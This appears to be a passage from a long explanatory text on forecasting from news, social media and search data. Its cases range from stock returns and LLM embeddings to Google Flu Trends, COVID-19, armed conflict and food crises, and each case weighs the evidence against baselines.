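Derwent Capital Markets, a London firm, hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and raised tens of millions of dollars for a hedge fund to trade on Twitter mood. The fund closed within a year. The firm then tried to sell its mood indicators to day traders, and later auctioned its assets for about £120,000, compared with a guide price of £5 million. Lachanski and Pav also mention MarketPsych, whose manager said that trading on sentiment and collective mood had been viable. The journalist who quoted him inferred from the past tense that the firm had stopped.

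These cases are weak evidence about the signals, because a fund can close for lack of clients, and a fund with a working signal has good reason to keep it secret. Still, a fund that predicted the Dow correctly on 87 percent of days would have had little trouble attracting money.

### Monthly forecasts from newspaper topics

Trading costs matter less to an investor who trades once a month. Adämmer and Schüssler (2019), in *Forecasting the Equity Premium*, used about 700,000 articles from the New York Times and Washington Post to forecast the S&P 500's monthly return in excess of the Treasury bill rate. They estimated 100 topics on articles from 1980 to 1995 and kept them fixed afterward. They made a separate forecast from each topic and used a rule based on past data to choose each month whether to average the forecasts or rely on a single one.

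From 1999 to 2018, the news-based forecast had a mean squared error 6.5 percent lower than a forecast using the historical average return. This is a relative RMSE of 0.97, a large improvement for stock returns, though it would be unimpressive for GDP. A simulated investor who used the news-based forecast gained substantially. News about geopolitics was more useful than news about the economy.

The gains came in falling markets, so the 20 years contain fewer independent successes than one would expect from 240 monthly forecasts. Adämmer and Schüssler argue that they need no correction for multiple testing because their method produces only one forecast a month, but they designed the switching rule themselves.

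### Event labels against embeddings

Forecasts for individual companies offer many more outcomes to learn from. In December 2026, Chun He tested several such forecasts on Dow Jones headlines about US companies from 2004 to 2025. The target was the return from the first market opening after the news to the next opening, excluding the immediate reaction that nobody could have traded on.

Most of the effect occurs in that immediate reaction. Shares had already risen 2.31 percent, relative to those of other companies in the news, by the first market opening after an analyst upgrade. They gained another 0.22 percent over the next day and very little after that.

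The simplest forecast was the average next-day return after each RavenPack event category over the previous eight years. These averages allow for good news that isn't followed by gains. For example, headlines reporting higher earnings came with an initial rise of 0.93 percent and then a fall of 0.20 percent over ten days, so a rule that bought after all good news would have lost money on them.

The rank correlation in the table, given in percent, measures how closely each forecast's ranking of the day's companies matched the ranking by actual return. The Sharpe ratios are for portfolios that buy the 10% of companies with the highest forecasts and sell short the 10% with the lowest. Equal-weighted portfolios put the same amount into each company, while value-weighted ones put more into larger companies.

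| Forecast | Rank correlation | Equal-weighted Sharpe ratio: before costs | After costs | Value-weighted: before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return by event category | 3.33% | 6.35 | 2.50 | 2.30 | −0.72 |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 2.41% | 4.92 | 0.79 | 1.21 | −1.58 |
| Llama-2 embeddings | 2.67% | 4.97 | 1.24 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| RavenPack's sentiment score | 2.63% | 5.02 | 0.75 | 1.72 | −1.66 |
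| Loughran-McDonald word count | 1.08% | 2.11 | −1.42 | 0.40 | −2.63 |

A rank correlation of 3.33 percent is tiny. In a random pair of companies, the one with the higher forecast would do better only about 51 percent of the time. The Sharpe ratio is still high because the portfolio spreads its bets over about 100 companies every day, which averages out much of the luck. The category portfolio earned 0.37 percent a day with a standard deviation of about 0.93 percent, a daily ratio of 0.40. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annualized Sharpe ratio of roughly 6.35.

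Trading costs remove most of the 0.37 percent daily return. The calculation assumes that replacing all the stocks on one side of the portfolio costs 0.10 percent, or 0.20 percent for small companies. Most of the holdings change every day because the news does, and the Sharpe ratios imply that costs took about 0.23 percentage points of the return. The value-weighted portfolio earned only 0.14 percent a day before costs, which was less than its trading costs of about 0.19 percent.

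Trading more slowly helps a little. Moving only a tenth of the way toward the new portfolio each day raised the value-weighted ratio for Llama-2 to 0.20 after costs, which is still poor. The equal-weighted ratios after costs look better, but an equal-weighted portfolio relies heavily on small companies, where a modest order can move the price. The calculation applies the same cost rate to orders of any size, so a big fund would probably earn much less than the table suggests.

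### What embeddings add to the labels

Adding embeddings to the category averages raised the rank correlation from 3.33 percent to 3.39 percent with RoBERTa and 3.54 percent with Llama-2, both statistically significant increases. The equal-weighted Sharpe ratio before costs rose to 6.92 and 6.83, respectively, but the value-weighted ratio and the squared error didn't improve significantly.

The details of a headline were mostly noise for the embedding forecasts. Chun He replaced each headline with a standard phrase, such as "Company analyst ratings change positive", and retrained the forecasts. The phrases left out the company's name and every detail of the story, yet the rank correlation rose to about 3.2 percent for both models.

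Revenue news was an exception. Returns were nearly the same after headlines about rising and falling revenue, so the category averages were weak predictors. Their rank correlation was 1.32 percent, compared with 2.32 percent for RoBERTa and 3.58 percent for Llama-2.

For earnings news, the *earnings surprise*, which is the difference between a company's reported earnings and what analysts expected, was a far better predictor than any of the text. Adding it to the event categories raised the rank correlation from 2.49 to 8.69 percent, while adding headline embeddings raised it only to 2.74 or 3.33 percent. The embedding forecasts depended little on the size of the reported figures. Multiplying or dividing the figure in a headline by ten moved the forecast by 0.3 standard deviations or less, but changing good news to bad moved it by about 2 standard deviations. Headlines also rarely include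 what analysts had expected, which traders need to judge the figure.

### Whether prices absorb news slowly

Chun He's paper re-examines two studies that both conclude that prices absorb news gradually. Yifei Chen, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu found that news embeddings predict returns over the next few trading days. Antoine Didisheim and colleagues (2026) removed the part of the embeddings that a company's known characteristics could explain, and found that the rest predicted returns up to 18 months ahead.

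Their explanation is plausible over a few days. Prices kept drifting for about 20 trading days after news about the smallest companies, while the drift ended within two days for large companies. Fewer analysts and investors follow small companies, so we would expect their prices to take longer to adjust.

The results at longer horizons are more doubtful, because news also describes things about a company that hardly change, such as its industry. These may accompany higher or lower average returns for years, even if traders absorb each new article immediately. To separate this explanation from slow absorption, Chun He split each company's monthly embedding into the average of its coverage over the previous year and the current month's departure from that average. If traders absorb news slowly, the departure should predict returns for many months, with its predictive power fading gradually.

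The table shows how much each part contributed to the yearly return of a strategy modeled on that of Didisheim and colleagues. Contributions are in percent before costs, with the strategy scaled to 10 percent volatility.

| Months after the news | Llama-2: past year's coverage | Llama-2: current month | RoBERTa: past year's coverage | RoBERTa: current month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
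| 4 | 23.0 | 1.3 | 6.1 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 24 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The contribution of the current month's news had nearly vanished by the fourth month but reappeared at 12 and 24 months, a pattern that is hard to reconcile with gradual absorption over 18 months. The later contribution came mostly from a three-month cycle that may reflect the timing of earnings announcements. For RoBERTa, it was larger than the contribution of past coverage at those horizons.

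With Llama-2, even news more than three years old predicted returns. A strategy using only such news had a Sharpe ratio of about 2 in the first months. Traders are unlikely to need that long to understand an article, so either the old coverage describes lasting features of the company or Llama-2 learned from its training data what happened to the company.

### Llama-2 around its training cutoff

If Llama-2 memorized which companies later did well, this should affect forecasts from all of a company's coverage and stop helping for returns after the model's September 2022 cutoff. The next table gives rank correlations between the same two parts of the embedding forecasts and next-day returns.

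| | 2004–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Past year's coverage, Llama-2 | 1.34% | 0.61% |
| Past year's coverage, RoBERTa | 0.68% | 0.85% |
| Current news, Llama-2 | 2.09% | 2.10% |
| Current news, RoBERTa | 2.29% | 1.87% |

Llama-2 lost more than half of its predictive power from past coverage, while RoBERTa, whose training text ended in 2019, lost none. Both models' results for current news changed much less. We would expect this pattern from memory, and a model fitted to these and other results attributes to memory 62 percent of the predictive power that Llama-2 had earlier drawn from past coverage.

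That percentage assumes that, without memory, both models' correlations would have changed in the same proportion. Memory also doesn't easily explain why Llama-2's advantage had largely disappeared by 2021, more than a year before its cutoff, though its training data may have contained little text from the last year or two before the cutoff. In the monthly strategy, past coverage became less useful after 2022 even for ChronoGPT, whose training text ended in 1999, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

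Llama-2's monthly strategy still had the highest Sharpe ratio of the three models after 2022, because current news made up for much of what past coverage had lost. That loss would not have been visible in the total return. Similarly, later training could have had a larger effect on some kinds of information than the small overall gain in the DatedGPT test suggests.

Memory also weakens the evidence from three-year-old news. The same strategy had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.43 with RoBERTa and 0.21 with ChronoGPT, and neither was significant. The rapid loss of value in the current month's news, which also occurred with RoBERTa, is therefore stronger evidence against slow absorption.

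### Why volatility is easier to forecast

Volatility measures how much a price moves in either direction. *Realized volatility* is the square root of the sum of squared returns over short intervals. If a share rises 1 percent in the morning and falls 1 percent in the afternoon, its return for the day is about zero, but its realized volatility is 1.4 percent.

When traders can predict a rise, they buy, and the price goes up until the rise is no longer predictable. Knowing that tomorrow will be volatile doesn't tell them whether to buy or sell, so volatility can stay predictable even when everyone expects it. Volatile days also tend to follow one another, so past volatility is a strong baseline.

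Bodilsen and Lunde (2025), in *Exploiting News Analytics for Volatility Forecasting*, added news to standard models of realized volatility. The tone of news about the domestic economy significantly improved forecasts for both individual stocks and the S&P 500, especially at long horizons. The tone of news about the company itself helped only modestly, but adding the number of overnight news items about the company significantly improved the forecast for the next period.

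A count may work better than tone because good and bad news can both cause large price movements. Overnight news arrives after the last session's volatility is known, so it can add information that past volatility doesn't contain. The difference in horizon also makes sense, because worries about the economy can last for months, while the reaction to most company news is over in days.

Option prices are a harder baseline to beat than past volatility. They rise when traders expect larger price swings, so they already contain a volatility forecast by people who have read the news.

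Older studies also found that text predicts trading volume better than it predicts the direction of prices. Tetlock reports that Antweiler and Frank's 2004 study of message boards linked the number of posts to volatility and trading volume but found no significant effect of optimistic posts on returns. In Tetlock's own data, trading was heavier the day after unusually gloomy or cheerful columns.

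## Search traffic as a predictor

Search queries show what people want to find out, rather than what they choose to publish in news articles and social media posts. People sometimes search before they do anything that an official statistic records. Someone with a fever, for example, may look up flu symptoms days before seeing a doctor. Most forecasters who use search data get it from Google Trends, a free website with data going back to 2004.

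### How Google makes a Trends series

Google Trends shows a term's relative popularity rather than its number of searches. For each week, Google takes a sample of searches from the chosen place and calculates the share that were for the term. It then rescales these shares so that the highest week in the chosen period equals 100, and rounds them to whole numbers. According to its help page, Google also drops repeated searches by the same person, shows rarely searched terms as zero, and adds random noise to protect privacy.

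The rescaling changes past values whenever a search term reaches a new peak. The table shows data for an invented search term, downloaded after week 3 and again after week 4.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per 100,000 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| First download | 50 | 75 | 100 | – |
| Second download | 25 | 38 | 50 | 100 |

A forecaster who adds the new value for week 4 to the first download gets 50, 75, 100, 100, which hides the doubling of searches that week. Using the second download in a historical test brings in information that nobody had at the time, because its value of 50 for week 3 shows that searches later reached twice that level. As with standardized tone scores, this can distort a test of a rule with a cut-off, such as "warn when the index passes 80".

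Google Trends puts up to five terms on a common scale and rounds the values, so a term that never reaches half a percent of the most popular term's peak comes back as all zeros. West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, avoids this by linking terms through a chain of others with intermediate popularity.

Values also change because Google draws a new sample each day. If 10 in every million searches are for a given term and the sample contains a million searches, the count will typically be off by about 3, or 32 percent. For a term 100 times as popular, the typical error is 3 percent. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, recommend averaging many downloads. *Well Googled is Half Done* (2021), a study of fashion sales, averages ten, which would cut the 32 percent error to 10 percent. But Google returns the same stored result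 until midnight UTC, so ten samples take ten days to collect, which is too long for a forecaster who needs this week's figure.

The safest remedy is to download the series repeatedly and save each copy with its date, so that a later test can use the data available on each forecast date, as with data vintages. In July 2025 Google (2025) announced an official Google Trends API that keeps the same scale across requests. This solves the rescaling problem, but the API covers only the latest 1,800 days, so anyone who wants a longer history on that scale has to save it. Google still describes the API as an alpha test and requires users to apply for access.

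### How Google Flu Trends chose its queries

The best-known search-based forecast is Google Flu Trends. It estimated the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a figure the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes one to two weeks late. Google could produce an estimate after about one day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method:

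1. They took the 50 million most common US queries and computed each one's weekly share of all searches.
2. They tested every query separately in nine regions, checking how well it reproduced the CDC's figures for weeks left out of the fitting.
3. They ranked the queries by their average correlation and added them together from the top of the list. Accuracy was best with 45 queries.
4. They fitted one equation to the combined share:

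logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches for the 45 queries, and logit(P) is ln[P/(1 − P)]. If β₁ is 1 and both shares are small, doubling Q roughly doubles the estimate of P.

The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures in the fitting period and 0.97 in 42 later weeks not used to build the model. This was a proper out-of-sample test, but it covered little more than one flu season and had no baseline. Flu changes gradually from week to week, so the CDC's own figure from two weeks earlier would also have correlated well.

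The researchers tested 50 million queries against only 128 weeks of data per region, so many fitted well just because they peaked in winter. "High school basketball" was among the top 100, and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". All 45 chosen queries concerned flu or related illnesses, but some could have been selected partly because they peaked in winter.

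### The missed pandemic and the overestimates

A new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States in spring 2009, and Flu Trends missed the first wave. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, report that flu-like illness peaked at 2.7 percent of medical visits, while Flu Trends estimated 1.5 percent. Flu Trends picked up only about 3 percent of the illness above the normal level for the time of year.

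Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), researchers at Google and the CDC, looked for the cause in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. They found that people searched less than expected for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Complications and their symptoms made up 48 percent of the search volume in the model. They also suggested that people use different words for flu in summer, and that worried people went to the doctor with milder symptoms. Ginsberg and colleagues had fitted the model only to weeks in the normal flu season, so it was not trained on any summer flu data.

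Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries, most of them containing the word "flu". The new model's correlation with the CDC's figures during the first wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the old one. But Google had fitted the new model to that wave, so the higher correlation is weak evidence of how well it would have done at the time. Cook and colleagues also left out two weeks of intense media coverage, which someone using the model live couldn't have done.

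The next table shows how much of the variation in the CDC's national figures each model explained, according to Olson and colleagues.

| Model | Fitting period | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 64% |
| Updated | 94% | 73% |

In the 2012–2013 season, the updated model overestimated the peak, putting it at 10.6 percent of visits when the CDC's figure was 6.1 percent, and placed it three weeks too late. Yet its estimates explained 90 percent of the week-to-week variation that season. RMSE would have revealed the overestimate, but correlation doesn't measure errors of scale, so a forecast that is always double the true value can have a perfect correlation.

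### The comparison with old official data

In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues compared Flu Trends with a simple model that used the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year, which the original study had not done. They found that Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Their average absolute error was 0.49 percentage points, against 0.31 for the simple model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23.

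Flu Trends was therefore worse than data that were already freely available, but adding the searches to the official data cut the error by about 25 percent. A later comparison by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues covered March 2007 to August 2015, when Google stopped publishing estimates. Flu Trends had an average error of 0.38 point over that period, nearly double the 0.20 from repeating the latest observed figure.

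Researchers have offered several explanations for the overestimates. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, mentions that news coverage prompts healthy people to search and that flu is hard to tell from illnesses with similar symptoms. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that panic among healthy people could exaggerate the estimates. Lazer and colleagues also blamed changes to Google's search engine, which had begun suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who looked up symptoms. Such changes could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill.

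Researchers outside Google can't easily tell these explanations apart, because the company never published the full list of queries. But all of them imply that the relationship between searches and illness changed, and a model with fixed coefficients can't adapt to that.

### ARGO's changing weights

ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data), which Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou published in 2015, addresses both weaknesses. It uses past flu data alongside the searches, and it re-estimates all its coefficients every week:

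yₜ = μ + Σⱼ αⱼ yₜ₋ⱼ + Σᵢ βᵢ xᵢₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the logit of the flu percentage in week t, and xᵢₜ is the search volume for term i on a log scale. The model uses 52 past weeks of flu data and 100 search terms. It is fitted to only the latest 104 weeks, so it has more coefficients than observations and needs a lasso.

Suppose the latest official figure is 3 percent and a news story doubles flu searches. The estimate from a model that uses only searches might jump from 3 to 6 percent. A model that weights the official figure by 0.7 and the search estimate by 0.3 would give only 3.9 percent. If searches stay too high for many weeks, re-estimating the model will also reduce the weight on them.

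Yang and colleagues found ARGO more accurate than the earlier search-based models, including the last version of Flu Trends. Those models were easy to beat, so the gain over forecasts from past flu data alone is more informative. In a simpler model of the same kind, Tobias Preis and Helen Susannah Moat found in 2014 that adding search data lowered the error by 52.7 percent at best. The 25 percent reduction in Lazer and colleagues' comparison may be closer to what a forecaster could expect.

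### Flu hospitalizations and deteriorating data

Ten years later, Santillana and Yang returned to the problem with a new target, weekly US flu hospitalizations. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) forecasts them from October 2022 to April 2024. Hospital figures come out a week late, so the model could use searches from the week it was forecasting.

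Google's data had become harder to use by then. In a download from 11 February 2024, 64 percent of the values for 161 flu terms in 52 locations were zero. Two weeks later, the share for the same terms and locations was 84 percent, and it stayed at or above that level. Djorno and colleagues suspect a change in Google's software. Changes to data collection in 2011, 2016 and 2022 also make it hard to compare values across a long series.

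They cleaned the data in three steps. First, they grouped terms that rise and fall together and asked Google for their combined volume, which is more likely to exceed the privacy threshold. In Tennessee, for example, the volume was zero in 96 percent of weeks for "cold virus", 63 percent for "high fever" and 86 percent for "symptoms of pneumonia", but only 40 percent for the combined series. Second, they smoothed the noisy series using only past values. Third, they removed long-term trends.

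The table gives RMSE relative to a model that uses only past hospitalizations, calculated from the study's squared errors.

| Search data | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Grouped | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.65 | 0.87 |

Raw searches made the forecasts worse, while fully cleaned ones lowered the RMSE by 35 percent nationally and 13 percent across the states. Grouping accounts for most of the national gain. But the model estimated coefficients for up to 35 search series from 104 weeks of data without shrinkage, so raw searches might have done better in a model like ARGO.

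The national result is less certain than its size suggests. It is based on only 80 weeks and two flu seasons, and the Diebold-Mariano test was only just significant (p = 0.044). The study was also retrospective, and a forecaster in 2022 would have had different samples of searches from those in a later download.

### COVID-19 cases and five outside signals

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* They forecast COVID-19 cases 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions, every day from June to December 2020. Their simple baseline used cases on the forecast date, one week earlier and two weeks earlier. It was competitive with many of the leading models submitted to the official US forecasting hub.

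They then added one signal at a time, with the same three lags. Three signals came from medical insurance claims, one from a Facebook survey that asked people whether they knew someone ill nearby, and one from Google searches about losing smell or taste. They refitted the models each day on the latest 21 days of data and scored seven quantiles of each forecast.

For most of the data, McDonald and colleagues used the figures available on each forecast date. This mattered because insurers keep adding claims for weeks. When they repeated the test with final figures, accuracy looked up to 10 percent better than it really was, and the ranking of the signals changed.

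All five signals generally improved the forecasts, but McDonald and colleagues call the gains modest. Even the best models beat a forecast of no change by only about 20 percent at the shortest horizons and 10 percent at the longest, and part of that improvement comes from the baseline model, which uses no outside signal. Two of the insurance signals helped most at short horizons and the survey at long ones. The benefit was less clear for whole states, where case counts are less noisy and the baseline is more accurate.

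A placebo test replaced each signal with random draws from its own history. The fake signals gave essentially no improvement, so the gains came from the content and timing of the real signals.

The signals helped least when cases were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning. Most helped when cases were flat or falling, and some made forecasts worse during upswings. McDonald and colleagues found that the signals led cases less during upswings, which may explain this.

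Google searches were the only signal that beat the baseline on average while cases were rising, but their test was also the least realistic. Google began publishing the search data only in September 2020, and at least a week late, but the study used final values with no delay. McDonald and colleagues argue that the delay was avoidable, which is reasonable if the question is how much searches could improve forecasts. But a forecaster in 2020 would have had search data at least a week old, and a week matters a lot when cases are growing by 25 percent or more in that time. The data were also missing for about two-thirds of the regions on average, and the researchers filled the gaps with zeros.

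### Car sales, unemployment and consumer spending

Choi and Varian tested search data as a predictor of economic series, including US car sales, claims for unemployment benefits, travel to Hong Kong and Australian consumer confidence. Their baseline model predicted car sales from sales one month and twelve months earlier. Adding searches related to trucks and car insurance lowered the average error by about 11 percent, and by 21 percent during the 2007–2009 recession. Across their examples, the gains were typically 5 to 20 percent.

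These were nowcasts, and the baselines contained only past values of the target, so the study doesn't show what search data adds to surveys or other quickly available data.

Later studies compared search data with stronger benchmarks. For US consumer spending, Simeon Vosen and Torsten Schmidt found in 2011 that a search index beat the two main consumer confidence surveys in almost every test. For US unemployment, Francesco D'Amuri and Juri Marcucci compared an index of job searches with benefit claims, surveys and measures of policy uncertainty. In their 2017 paper, models with the job-search index beat most of the others, especially at longer horizons, and their quarterly forecasts were more accurate than the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Ellingsen and colleagues' news topics did not beat that survey for GDP, consumption or investment. One possible reason is that job searches are more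 closely tied to unemployment than newspaper topics are to investment.

Daniel Borup and Erik Christian Montes Schütte used a large set of search terms to forecast US employment growth and report good accuracy even a year ahead. Google's search data start in 2004, so studies from before the pandemic could include only one US recession. They therefore share the weakness of the news studies whose gains came mostly from 2008 and 2009.

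Choosing search terms with hindsight is another risk. In 2013 Preis, Moat and Stanley reported that searches for financial terms tended to rise before large stock market falls, and that a simulated trading strategy based on these searches was profitable. Damien Challet's group repeated the test with the names of diseases, cars and computer games. These unrelated terms worked just as well, and "bone cancer" and the game "Moon Patrol" did better than the original terms. The profits therefore probably came from trying many terms on the same past prices.

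### Searches in the age of chatbots

People now ask chatbots many questions that they would once have typed into Google. Google Trends measures each topic's share of all searches, so this shift distorts the data only if chatbots replace a larger fraction of searches on some topics than on others. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 searches are about flu. If chatbots replace 20 percent of searches on every topic, 80 of the remaining 80,000 are about flu, and the share is unchanged. But if they replace 40 percent of flu searches and 20 percent of the rest, flu's share falls by about 25 percent, even if the epidemic is the same size.

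Google's AI products also run their own searches while preparing an answer. Google says Trends leaves out internal searches by AI Mode and AI Overviews, so they should not inflate the figures.

It is unclear how much the mix of searches has changed, partly because outsiders can't see what people ask chatbots. In *We Need Google Trends for AI*, Marsh (2026) calls for AI companies' usage data to be available in a similar form. He is concerned with the social effects of chatbots' answers, but forecasters could use the data to check whether questions about symptoms or jobs have moved from search engines to chatbots. Until that data is available, a model like ARGO can still adjust its weights after official figures show that searches have become less informative, though this adjustment could take months with a two-year training window.

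## Conflict, food crises and electricity demand

Past values predict some targets very well. A country that has just stopped fighting often starts again, a district short of food is usually still short three months later, and electricity demand follows a similar pattern every week. News can improve these forecasts only by helping to predict changes that past values don't, and such changes may be rare.

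### Past violence and new conflicts

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) forecast whether armed conflict would break out in a country the following month. They defined an outbreak as a month with at least one conflict death after a month with none, and left out months when fighting was already under way. Their data cover more than 190 countries from 1989 to August 2020 and contain 2,112 outbreaks.

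Just after violence stops, the chance that it will resume the next month is close to 40 percent. Almost 90 percent of outbreaks happen within two years of the previous conflict. After ten years of peace, the monthly risk is about 0.2 percent.

Mueller and Rauh measured past violence by the number of months since the last conflict death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500. They measured news coverage by the shares of 30 topics in 4.3 million articles and the number of words written about each country. They re-estimated the topics and refitted a random forest every month, so each test forecast from February 2005 onward used only earlier text.

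The table shows how well each set of predictors ranked months by risk, measured by AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Predictors | All outbreaks | After ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

News added nothing to the overall result but accounted for nearly all the accuracy in countries with a long peace. The 0.53 for past violence is unsurprising, because every country in that column has gone at least ten years without a conflict death, so the three measures of past violence hardly differ between countries. A fairer baseline, which uses political institutions, child mortality and conflicts in neighboring countries, scored 0.69, compared with 0.82 for news in the same countries and months. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap because few conflicts break out after a long peace.

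Some of the news model's advantage may come from country size. The word count was among the six most influential predictors in the combined model, and large countries get more coverage and are also more likely to have at least one conflict death in a given month. Adding population to the baseline would test this. The model may also be better at identifying which countries are dangerous than at predicting when violence will start. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mueller and Rauh (2018) addressed this problem by using only changes in topics within each country, and found that these changes predicted conflict well.

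News was less important for predicting larger conflicts, where earlier, smaller-scale killing gave about as much warning. In countries that had gone ten years without a month of at least 50 deaths, forecasts of such a month scored 0.83 using past violence, 0.81 using news, and 0.86 using both.

The results also depended on the model. A random forest can first separate countries by past violence and then use the news differently in each group. A penalized logistic regression gives each predictor the same weight in every country, and adding past violence to the news lowered its AUC for countries that had long been at peace from 0.74 to 0.64.

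### Precision and recall for rare outbreaks

*Precision* is the share of warnings followed by an outbreak, and *recall* is the share of outbreaks preceded by a warning. For example, a forecaster might warn about every country with recent violence and no others.

| | Country-months | Outbreaks | Warnings | Outbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent violence | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Long peace | 10,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

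Overall, precision is 20 percent and recall is 91 percent, yet the forecaster misses every new conflict. Suppose a news model adds 500 warnings in the peaceful countries and catches 10 of their 20 outbreaks. Overall recall rises only to 95 percent and precision falls to 14 percent, so these figures barely reflect the improvement. In the peaceful countries, the model gives false alarms in only 5 percent of the months without an outbreak, which would look good on a measure such as AUC, but 49 of every 50 warnings are wrong.

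Whether such warnings are worth having depends on what people do with them. Mueller and Rauh assume, for illustration, that an outbreak costs $100 billion and that preventive action costs $1 billion and works one time in four. Acting pays if

risk × 0.25 × $100 billion > $1 billion

or when the risk is above 4 percent. For a country with the usual 0.2 percent risk after a long peace, the news would have to raise the estimate twentyfold. In their past forecasts, the cheapest cutoff was 4.7 percent. It would have led to about 25 interventions a month, with an outbreak following 16 percent of the warnings. If prevention worked only one time in twenty, the cutoff would rise to about 20 percent.

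The model missed the August 2020 outbreak in Belarus. It also gave a false alarm for Lesotho in 2014, when there was gunfire during a reported coup attempt but the data recorded no outbreak.

### Live conflict forecasts

*Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes a version that has published monthly forecasts since July 2021. In tests beginning in 2010, the combined model forecast whether, within the next year, a country would have a month with more than 0.5 conflict deaths per million people. It caught half of all outbreaks with a precision of over 80 percent. For outbreaks after five years of peace, precision and recall were both about 20 percent. Out of 50 such outbreaks, the model would catch about 10, and it would also give about 40 false alarms.

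The news-only model correctly predicted 82 percent of escalations over the next three months, compared with 71 percent for the combined model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the text contains signals of change that past violence doesn't. But when the level of violence stayed the same, the news-only model was right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the combined model. The news-only model correctly predicted about 150 more escalations but wrongly predicted a change about 7,500 more times, so it may predict change too often.

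The news-only forecast has a clearer advantage in timing. It usually comes out in the first week of the month, while the combined forecast depends on new death counts that arrive around the 20th.

Another live system, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), makes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs VIEWS with Uppsala University. PRIO lists past violence, socioeconomic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions among its inputs, but does not mention news text.

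Recent papers disagree about how much further text could improve conflict forecasts. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) still describes past violence as the most powerful predictor and notes that newspapers cover national events more than local ones, which makes it hard to forecast where in a country violence will occur. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) attributes text's limited contribution more to topic models, which reduce the news to a few topic shares and discard most of the text. It uses embeddings of the groups involved instead.

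### Food crises and the causes mentioned in the news

*Predicting food crises using news streams* (Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger, 2023) forecasts food insecurity in individual districts, using the five-phase scale published by the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which runs from minimal food insecurity to famine. The main comparison covers 1,162 districts in 21 countries from July 2009 to 2020.

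They collected 11.2 million English-language articles and turned them into features in four steps:

1. They started with 13 phrases such as "famine" and used software to find sentences that linked them to a cause. In a sentence about floods and pests ravaging crops and raising the risk of famine, it picked out "floods" and "pests".
2. They added causes from 93 academic studies and phrases with similar meanings, for a total of 1,949.
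3. They calculated each phrase's monthly share of the articles about a district, its province and its country.
4. They kept the 167 phrases that helped predict the food phase in data up to July 2010, before the test period.

The traditional baseline used much more information than a regression on past values. It included six quarters of data on past phases, conflict, food prices, rainfall, vegetation and evaporation, and fixed features such as population and land use. The table gives results for forecasts three months ahead, with recall for the three models measured at 80 percent precision. A crisis outbreak is a rise to phase 3 or higher that lasts at least two periods.

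| Forecast | RMSE | Crisis outbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET experts | 0.189 | 51% (at 71% precision) |
| Traditional data | 0.149 | 62% |
| News and past phases | 0.099 | 77% |
| Traditional data and news | 0.082 | 91% |

Adding news to the traditional data gave a relative RMSE of 0.55. If every error were exactly one phase, the combined model would be wrong in 0.7 percent of cases, compared with 2.2 percent for the traditional model. News also improved forecasts made up to 12 months ahead.

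Hindsight could have contributed to this large gain, because the candidate phrases came from articles published up to 2020. But a phrase that mattered only in a later crisis would probably have failed the test on data up to 2010. About 19 of the 1,949 phrases would have passed that test by chance, far fewer than the 167 that did. Adding the experts' forecasts to the models made no significant difference, and 92 percent of the articles that mentioned the selected phrases also mentioned causes such as conflict, weather and pests. This suggests that journalists were not simply repeating official food warnings.

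A more likely explanation is that the traditional data were late or incomplete. In Jamaame, Somalia, conflict news began rising five months before the food phase worsened in July 2011, but the conflict data showed no deaths there until summer 2012. In Yambio, South Sudan, news about pests peaked in September 2016, four months before the vegetation index showed the worst damage. Balashankar and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often news preceded the traditional data, but they suggest that better local data could replace some of the news text.

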